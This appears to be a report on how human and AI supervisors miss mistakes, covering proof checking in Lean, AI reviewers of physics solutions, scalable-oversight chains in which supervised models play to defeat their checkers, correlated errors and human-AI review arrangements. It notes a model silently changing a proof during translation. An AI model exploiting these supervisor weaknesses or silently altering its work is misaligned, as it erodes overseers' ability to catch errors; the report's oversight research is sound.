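Expertise helps when supervisors miss mistakes because they don't understand the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers resolved more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did, although the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Expertise helps less when mistakes are rare, since trained radiologists and baggage screeners also miss rare targets more often.

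Mackworth found that feedback helps against declining attention, and it may have helped the programmers in their second round. Reviewers seldom get feedback, because a missed mistake may never be found or may be found months later in another department. An organisation therefore has to look for missed mistakes and tell the reviewers about them. Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when finding them earned more than finding common ones, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

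To give airport screeners feedback, software inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells a screener who spots it that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 102 students who searched for a T among L-shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Students caught more of the Ts in these trials when the researchers added either 50 trials with a planted T or a block of trials in which half had one, both with feedback. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

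In a second experiment, the students looked for two different letters and improved most on the one that appeared more often in the planted trials. An organisation should therefore plant mistakes that resemble the ones it expects, though this would not have prepared anyone for KataGo's misjudgement of rings before its discovery. Further tests suggested that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

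Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was adding short periods in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so planted cases might still help a single reader.

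Another option is to give supervisors fewer, better-chosen cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions. Some graders in the study by Faas and colleagues preferred a similar approach and concentrated on borderline cases. Reviewers then have more time for each case, and a larger share of the cases they see contains mistakes.

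The improvement in review has to make up for the mistakes that nobody reviews. If a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions containing 20 harmful mistakes and misses half of the mistakes, ten get through. If a trigger instead selects 500 decisions containing 15 of the mistakes, the reviewer has 20 times as long for each decision, and 3% of the decisions are wrong instead of 0.2%. The other five mistakes are never reviewed. If the reviewer's miss rate falls to 20%, another three get through, for a total of eight. If it falls only to 40%, the total is 11, which is worse than before. The break-even point is a miss rate of one third, assuming that the five unreviewed mistakes are no more harmful than the others. That assumption could be wrong for a trigger based on the system's confidence, because it leaves out mistakes the system makes confidently.

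## How often AI supervisors miss mistakes

AI supervisors don't get tired, so they should avoid the decline in attention that affects people. They can still miss mistakes, and how many they miss depends on the kind of AI supervisor.

| Supervisor | What it can guarantee | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that checks a formal property | That the property holds, if the program has no bug | Everything the property leaves out |
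| A model that reviews another system's work | Nothing | Any kind of mistake, at a rate that researchers can measure |
| A chain of models, each of which checks a stronger one | Nothing | Any kind of mistake, and one failure early in the chain can undermine every later check |

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is the clearest example of a fixed program acting as a supervisor. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for exact mathematical arguments. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

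The checker can be far less capable than the system it checks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean ran the code through its checker and the next day declared "full confidence" in the proof.

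Lean has had bugs, including at least one in its kernel. Mathematicians therefore run important proofs through several checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. They did this for the Riemann hypothesis, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

Code written by an AI system needs further tests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes tests of whether the whole project compiles, whether the compiler processes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last test, an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

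Even a flawless proof checker can't verify that a formal statement expresses what its author meant. According to Lean's manual, the check is meaningful only if it does. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) gives mathematicians the same warning. Suppose a company wants proof that its payment program never pays a bill twice, but the formal statement is only that it never pays the same invoice number twice. The checker can correctly accept the proof, and the program may still pay a bill twice if the supplier sends it under two numbers.

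People therefore still have to check the statement, but this can be much less work than checking the proof. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes only a few lines to state once the standard definitions are in place. Formally stating that an agent must not harm a customer is much harder, and a proof checker is of little use until someone has done so.

### The withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's figure of about 42% of the main results.

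A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

Xena and *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) both report that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Nobody had run the Lean checker on these proofs, so the error isn't one that it missed. It would have rejected a faithful formal version of the faulty argument.

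The three withdrawals are only weak evidence that formal checking works, even though all came from the unchecked part of the release. They stem from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a randomly placed error would have had about a 55% chance of being in one of those manuscripts. The way the checker works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs, but that trust is still provisional here. According to Xena, nobody has systematically run the further tests that AI-written Lean code requires.

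We also can't infer a mistake rate from three withdrawals out of 722 papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that nobody has verified in Lean, which are more than half of the total. Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit. In either case, any review the company did before publication missed the error.

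### When the checked proof is a different proof

Lean may accept a proof that doesn't match the written argument published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this true statement, based on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code had passed might think the original argument was sound, although it is easy to refute by setting x to 0, where the false factorisation gives −1 and the polynomial gives 1.

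They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean version. One lemma in the written proof controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The two versions also differ in a bound involving the fluid's pressure and in the argument for that bound.

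The theorem is probably true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but not to reuse the paper's stronger bound, which the checker never tested. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the bound is wrong.

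They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. This result is about all possible texts, so we can't use it to estimate how often translations go wrong in practice. That would require comparing a large sample of papers with their Lean versions.

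### Models that review physics solutions

Most work has no formal version, so a fixed program can't check it in this way, but a language model can try. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models find errors in physics solutions that other models wrote.

The researchers took 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and had three models solve each one in numbered steps. A separate group of AI models looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and physicists did the same for 174 of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. Of the solutions, 130 were entirely correct, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 had a correct final answer but contained a false step. The researchers did not plant any of the errors.

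The table gives the results when the reviewers saw only the question and the solution. A solution counts as flawed if it contains any false step.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.8% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.2% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.4% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1% | 17.8% |
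| Claude Fable 5 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has by far the lowest miss rate, but only because it flagged almost everything. Fable 5 was the best reviewer overall. (Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its result may understate what it can do.)

A false alarm rate of 3.9% is quite low when 45% of the solutions are flawed, as they were here, but if only one in 1,000 were flawed, a reviewer with Fable 5's rates would raise about 54 false alarms for every flawed solution it caught. People tend to miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare. The models judged each solution separately, so a long run of correct solutions could not make them expect the next one to be correct.

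On average, the reviewers flagged 62% of the flawed solutions but correctly identified the first false step in only 26%. The labels may explain part of this gap, because when the physicists and the AI group both named a step, they named the same one only 51% of the time. A reviewer who objects for the wrong reason can still stop a bad result, but whoever repairs the work may then change a correct step.

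### How a supplied answer changes the review

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the reviewers the correct final answer and told them it was correct. The average miss rate fell from 38.1% to 16.4%, and the average false alarm rate fell from 34.5% to 24.3%.

The reviewers' miss rate fell on solutions with a wrong final answer, where they only had to compare two answers, but there is no sign that they became better at checking arguments. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, their catch rate was 8.3 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.6 lower to 3.0 higher. Most of these false steps were harmless because the solver repaired them or they did not affect the answer, and only two of the 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. But a reviewer who looks mainly at results could also miss an agent that reaches an acceptable result by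 forbidden means.

The researchers then gave seven of the reviewers solutions with a wrong final answer and told them that this answer was known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the reviewers flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. Strong reviewers were also misled; for example, Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one.

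Reviewers given a false answer also passed solutions whose errors they had caught without one. In 177 cases, a reviewer had previously identified the exact first false step without seeing any answer. With the false answer, the reviewers passed 98 of these solutions (55%), compared with two when they had the true answer. False answers that contradicted correct solutions raised the share flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the reviewer blamed a particular step that was sound.

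This closely resembles automation bias in people. A reviewer can reasonably rely on information it has been told is correct, but its miss rate then depends on the quality of that information. Reference answers can also be wrong without anyone lying. Of the 99 exam questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically defective. An organisation could guard against this by recording the reviewer's verdict before showing it the expected answer, then checking again if the verdict changes.

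### Other subjects

A reviewer's miss rate in physics may be a poor predictor of its miss rate in other subjects. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked the errors in it, so researchers can test whether a reviewer rejects a solution for the right reason.

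The leading models of the time varied considerably in how well they criticised these solutions, and experts did better than the best model on some tasks. Current models may have overtaken the experts, but the variation is still a reason to test a reviewer on the kind of work it will supervise. For some of the collections, models wrote flawed solutions on request and experts reviewed or rewrote them. These flaws may be easier or harder to find than the ones that models produce by accident.

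### Chains of supervision

A model might be able to supervise a much stronger system through a chain of intermediate models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

They treat each check as a game between a supervisor and a system that is trying to defeat it, and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the supervisor has a score of S and its opponent has a score of T, the supervisor's chance of winning is

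P = 1 / (1 + 10^((T − S)/400))

The supervisor wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 91% when it is 400 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These scores measure skill at one particular game, which is different from general ability. The researchers assume that skill depends on general ability g as follows:

- Below a threshold g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, and small gains in ability don't help.
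- Between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, skill rises in a straight line. Its slope shows how many points of skill one point of general ability is worth.
- Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and more ability makes no difference.

Supervisors and their opponents have separate lines because the same model may be better at one role than the other. To estimate the lines, the researchers had models of different strengths play each other and fitted the scores to the win rates.

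A chain divides the gap in general ability into n equal steps. Every step has to succeed, since a model that wrongly passes its check becomes the supervisor for the next step. The chain's chance of success is therefore the product

P(chain) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Each extra step makes the individual checks easier but adds another chance to fail. The table shows this trade-off for a gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The supervisor's head start is its lead in skill over an opponent of the same general ability.

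| Supervisor's head start | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

A chain is worse than a single check unless the supervisor has a head start, and even then it can help only up to a point. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend forms of supervision in which the supervisor has the advantage at equal ability and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does. Proof checking favours the supervisor to an extreme degree, since a small fixed program can check the most capable model's proofs.

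The researchers applied the theory to four games and calculated how often the best chain would succeed in each, given a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | Chain succeeds | Chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The Debate result is less impressive than it looks because the supervisor judges which of two debaters is right, and guessing would succeed half the time. In the other three games, random play almost never wins. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

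These failure rates don't measure how often current supervisors miss ordinary mistakes. The researchers told the supervised models to play to win, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to hide it. The games are also highly simplified. Most of the models are now well out of date, and the lines fitted to their results may not hold for stronger models.

The measure of general ability is also questionable. The researchers used Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and a model can rise in the ranking by writing answers that are pleasant to read. A 400-point gap means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, so the results concern a supervisor that ranks far below the model it supervises.

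The researchers also didn't run a complete chain. They tested single checks and multiplied the fitted probabilities, which assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. This assumption could be wrong if several models make the same mistakes.

The product rule still shows how reliable each step would have to be. For a chain of five independent steps to succeed 99% of the time, each must succeed 99.8% of the time, which under the Elo formula requires a lead of about 1,080 points at every step. If developers had to repeat the whole chain for each new generation of models, and each repetition had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would reach 50% after 69 repetitions.

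## What is gained by combining human and AI supervisors

A chain of AI supervisors fails if any one of them fails. When several supervisors check the same decision, a mistake gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose a person and an AI system each miss 10% of harmful mistakes, and either can stop a decision. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of harmful mistakes (10% of 10%). In practice, supervisors often miss the same mistakes, and a second supervisor then adds much less.

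### The effect of a shared blind spot

Suppose both supervisors are blind to the same 5% of mistakes and are otherwise independent. Each still misses 10% overall, so outside the blind spot each misses 5 of the remaining 95 mistakes in every hundred, or about 5.3%. Jointly they miss the whole blind spot and 5.3% of 5.3% of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The joint miss rate is 5.3% instead of 1%. A third supervisor with the same blind spot and miss rate lowers it only to about 5.0%.

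In general, let b be the share of mistakes in the blind spot and m₁ to mₖ the miss rates of k supervisors. A supervisor with miss rate m misses (m − b)/(1 − b) of the mistakes outside the blind spot, so the joint miss rate is

M = b + (1 − b) × (m₁ − b)/(1 − b) × … × (mₖ − b)/(1 − b)

In the formula, adding a supervisor reduces the product but not b. A weak supervisor who misses different mistakes from the others can therefore help more than a strong one who misses the same mistakes. If the third supervisor missed half of all mistakes independently of the other two, the joint miss rate would fall from 5.3% to 2.6%.

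Misses can also overlap because some mistakes are simply harder for everyone. For two supervisors with the same miss rate m, whose misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is

M = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 10%, this gives 1% if ρ is 0 and 10% if ρ is 1. In the example with the 5% blind spot, ρ is 0.47.

Both formulas assume that one objection is enough to stop a decision, which increases false alarms. Two supervisors with independent false alarm rates of 1% would together stop about 2% of correct decisions. Requiring both to object would almost eliminate false alarms, but 19% of mistakes would get through even if the supervisors' misses were independent.

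### Programs that failed together

The classic test of independence concerned software. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

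The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Copying is an unlikely explanation, since the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes unusual faults more easily than common ones. If the second explanation is right, mistakes that survive one check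 will tend to survive the next.

The programs were short and written by students, so the tenfold figure may not apply elsewhere. A majority vote among the 27 programs would also still be correct if only two failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson conclude only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently. People have started experimenting with many versions again now that AI has made writing code cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

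### Mistakes that AI models share

Using AI models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, after allowing for chance. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so 82% agreement is no sign of similarity. The researchers' measure is

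κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and rises as their answers become more alike. It also accounts for whether two models choose the same wrong option and how confident they are. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Such similarity can affect supervision. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were right, without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the study adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, judged 71% of the answers from a small model of its own family to be correct and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the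 test (51% against 41%). The study is correlational, and its similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. Its models are also now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on mathematics and science questions. The correlation averaged 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. If two supervisors each missed 10% of mistakes and their misses had these correlations, both would miss the same mistake in 7.1%, 5.7% and 5.2% of cases, respectively. Using different families helps, but the joint miss rate is still far above the 1% expected if the misses were independent. These rates are only an illustration, because Liu's models were solving problems rather than checking solutions.

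Liu also tested how reliable a panel of models is when it is unanimous. Four models from different families independently answered 198 graduate-level science questions. On six questions, all four gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Liu excludes two of the six because the answers were correct but formatted differently from the official ones. On the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption. On one, for example, they gave a chemical energy per mole when the official answer was the same quantity per gram, which is arguably a dispute about units.

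A supervisor who relies on unanimity needs to know how often a unanimous answer is wrong. On the science questions, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were right, which implies that the panel was unanimous on about 26 of the 198 questions and wrong on six of them. Those six are 3% of all the questions but about 23% of the unanimous answers. Even if the two disputed answers count as right, about 15% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On 500 competition mathematics problems, 99.5% of unanimous answers were right, so agreement between models can be excellent evidence in one subject and rather weak evidence in another.

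Shared mistakes can even be predictable. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, changed one condition in textbook problems so that the usual method no longer applied, and worked out in advance which wrong answer it would give. In one case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly that answer. A supervisor who asked a second model to repeat the calculation would probably have received the same wrong number. Stronger models made such mistakes much less often. On altered problems whose original version the model could solve, the failure rate ranged from 36% for the weakest configuration to 3% for the strongest.

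### Whether people miss different mistakes

People and models learn in different ways, so we would expect them to share fewer blind spots. For example, models are weak at visual perception and clearly miss things that people see. However, these differences make a combination better only if someone can tell whose judgement to follow.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

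Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. The last column shows how often at least one of the two supervisors, human or AI, would be right if their errors were independent.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

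In both tasks, someone who always knew whether to trust the human or the AI could have done much better than either alone. People came close to this in the bird task, but in the review task they made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The results are therefore good evidence against leaving that decision to a supervisor who performs worse than the AI, as human supervisors of a superhuman system do on average by definition. They are much weaker evidence against letting a supervisor pause a decision or call an expert. They also concern average performance, which could fall slightly while the number of catastrophic mistakes falls a lot. The experiments were published between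 January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate all current AI systems.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The combination's average effect was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is credibly different from zero. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the effect was clearly negative (−0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain the pattern. Still, people may well need to see an AI system fail before they can learn when to doubt it.

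### Who caught whose errors in X-ray experiments

Records from real work show more clearly which errors people and AI agents catch. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents at a synchrotron, a large source of intense X-rays. A lead agent delegated the work to other agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose the next measurement. An AI audit then traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

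In the three sessions, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught someone else's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The lead agent caught others' errors in 18%, 25% and 22%, and also caught many of its own. A single participant introduced, caught and fixed the same error in only 7% to 13% of corrections.

The agents and the scientist caught different kinds of error. The agents caught the scientist giving the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist often noticed that a result looked wrong in a plot. In one case, the lead agent had checked the setting and confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw that the measured points still lay on a grid of 0.05 mm. Another agent then found and corrected the fault in the code.

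The audit can't provide a miss rate, because an error that everyone missed doesn't appear among the corrections. It also covers only one scientist, and AI models did most of the labelling. A human annotator confirmed 62% to 86% of the sampled chains of events, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the examples support the idea that people and agents can catch different errors when they look at different evidence.

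### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four arrangements for supervising 100,000 decisions, 100 of which are harmful mistakes. Each supervisor misses 10% of the mistakes, including 5% that every supervisor misses, and has an independent false alarm rate of 1%. Any third reviewer is a person who has the same rates and misses the same 5%.

| Arrangement | Mistakes missed | Correct decisions stopped | Human reviews |
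|---|---|---|---|
| A person and an AI both check everything, and either can stop a decision | 5.3 | about 2,000 | 100,000 |
| The AI checks everything, and a person reviews only its objections | 14.7 | 10 | about 1,100 |
| As above, but the person also checks a random 5% of what the AI passed | 14.5 | about 60 | about 6,000 |
| A person and an AI both check everything, and a third reviewer settles disagreements | 5.8 | 30 | about 102,000 |

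Having a person review only what the AI flags saves almost 99% of the human work, but this arrangement misses more mistakes than the AI alone would, because the person never sees the mistakes the AI overlooked and wrongly dismisses some of its correct objections. Having the person also check a sample of the work the AI passed hardly changes this.

A third reviewer removes nearly all the false alarms and lets through only slightly more mistakes. If stopping is safe, a third reviewer may not be needed. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red.

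The table probably overstates how well the arrangements in which a person checks everything would work, because people miss more when mistakes are rare. Only one in 1,000 of all decisions contains a mistake, compared with about one in 12 of those the AI objects to. But even if the person's miss rate rose to 30%, the two supervisors in the first row would still miss only 6.3 mistakes. A bigger concern is that the two reviews may not be independent. If the person sees the AI's verdict first, automation bias can make two reviews little better than one.

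### A simulation of food-benefit checks

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a choice between such arrangements for SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's costs. A state can reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before it pays. The simulation compares three ways to direct those checks:

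- In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks the cases and staff search the riskiest ones for errors.
- In AI-based review, a language model flags specific discrepancies and staff check only the flags.
- In combined review, staff check the flags first and then search the riskiest cases without flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the threshold, risk-based review brought 25 below it, AI-based review 19, and combined review 26. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

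The weakness of AI-based review comes from income that applicants never reported, which Chohlas-Wood assumes the AI can't detect because it leaves no trace in the documents. Depending on how much the AI is assumed to detect, AI-based review succeeds in 14 to 27 jurisdictions, while combined review succeeds in at least 25. Combined review is therefore much less sensitive to what the AI misses.

But the simulation involved no real AI system. It also assumes that staff have a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in the part of a case they search, even if the errors come from unreported income. This seems optimistic for a ten-minute check of the same documents. If staff miss the same errors as the AI, adding them helps less than the simulation suggests. Combined review can also miss errors because staff don't search flagged cases for further ones, which is one reason it failed in the District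 of Columbia.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial was a large randomised test of combining radiologists with AI in breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the trial's AI system sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two. The system also gave the radiologists decision support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening.

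*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women.

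The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by this measure, but the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the share of cancers found at screening did rise significantly, by 6.7 percentage points. According to epocrates, that share was 73.8% in the standard group, so the miss rate fell from about 26% to 20%. These miss rates count every interval cancer as a miss, although some tumours probably grew after the examination. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

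In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test an AI filter. The AI's risk assessment determined which examinations got a second reader. The AI also supported the radiologists' decisions, so they were not independent of it, and the trial can't separate the effect of that support from the effect of assigning readers by risk.

A second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists from seeing the AI's results. An examination with a high enough AI risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The AI alone found 98% as many cancers as the two radiologists. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore increased the number of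 cancers found by only about 6%.

### The best arrangement for amateur-visible mistakes

If an AI supervisor shares the system's blind spot, it is a poor filter for choosing which decisions a person reviews, because it can pass mistakes that any layperson would notice. Suppose that 20 of 100 harmful mistakes are obvious to a layperson but missed by the AI supervisor, and that a person catches 90% of such mistakes in the decisions she reviews. She catches 18 of the 20 if she reviews every decision, about one if she reviews the decisions the AI flags and a random 5% of the rest, and none if she reviews only the flagged decisions.

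When a single mistake could do serious harm, a person and an AI supervisor should both check every decision, and each should record a verdict before seeing the other's. Either should be able to pause a decision but not replace it, and an expert should settle disagreements. The person should look at the result itself, such as a route drawn over a maze or a plot of measured points, because an AI-written summary may leave out what the AI overlooked.

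For less serious decisions, the AI supervisor can check every one while a person reviews only its objections and a random sample of the decisions it approves. This saves a lot of human time compared with checking everything twice. Each mistake the sample reveals may belong to a class that the AI supervisor always misses. If a fixed program can test for that class, developers can run it as a sanity check on every later decision.

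## What makes a failure rate acceptable

Some mistakes get through even when a person and an AI system both check every decision, so someone has to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. An acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding this, together with the reasons for the rule. The table compares four acceptance criteria.

| Criterion | Ground | Established use | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
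| Absolute limit | Nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, whatever others gain | British nuclear regulation | A tiny risk to each of very many people |
| Comparison with a human or the existing system | A replacement should not make things worse | European transport regulation | A system that is safer on average but more dangerous for some people |
| Balance of costs and benefits | Money and effort should go where they prevent the most harm | British health and safety law | A large risk to a few people that benefits many others |
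| Precautionary rule | Nobody can undo a ruinous harm or learn from it in time | Large radioactive releases | A refusal that carries a risk of ruin too |

Regulators usually combine several criteria. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets a limit on the highest risks and weighs costs against benefits below that limit. It also expects good practice at every level of risk, but it doesn't expect the state of the art everywhere, because furniture makers would then have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

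### Limits on individual risk

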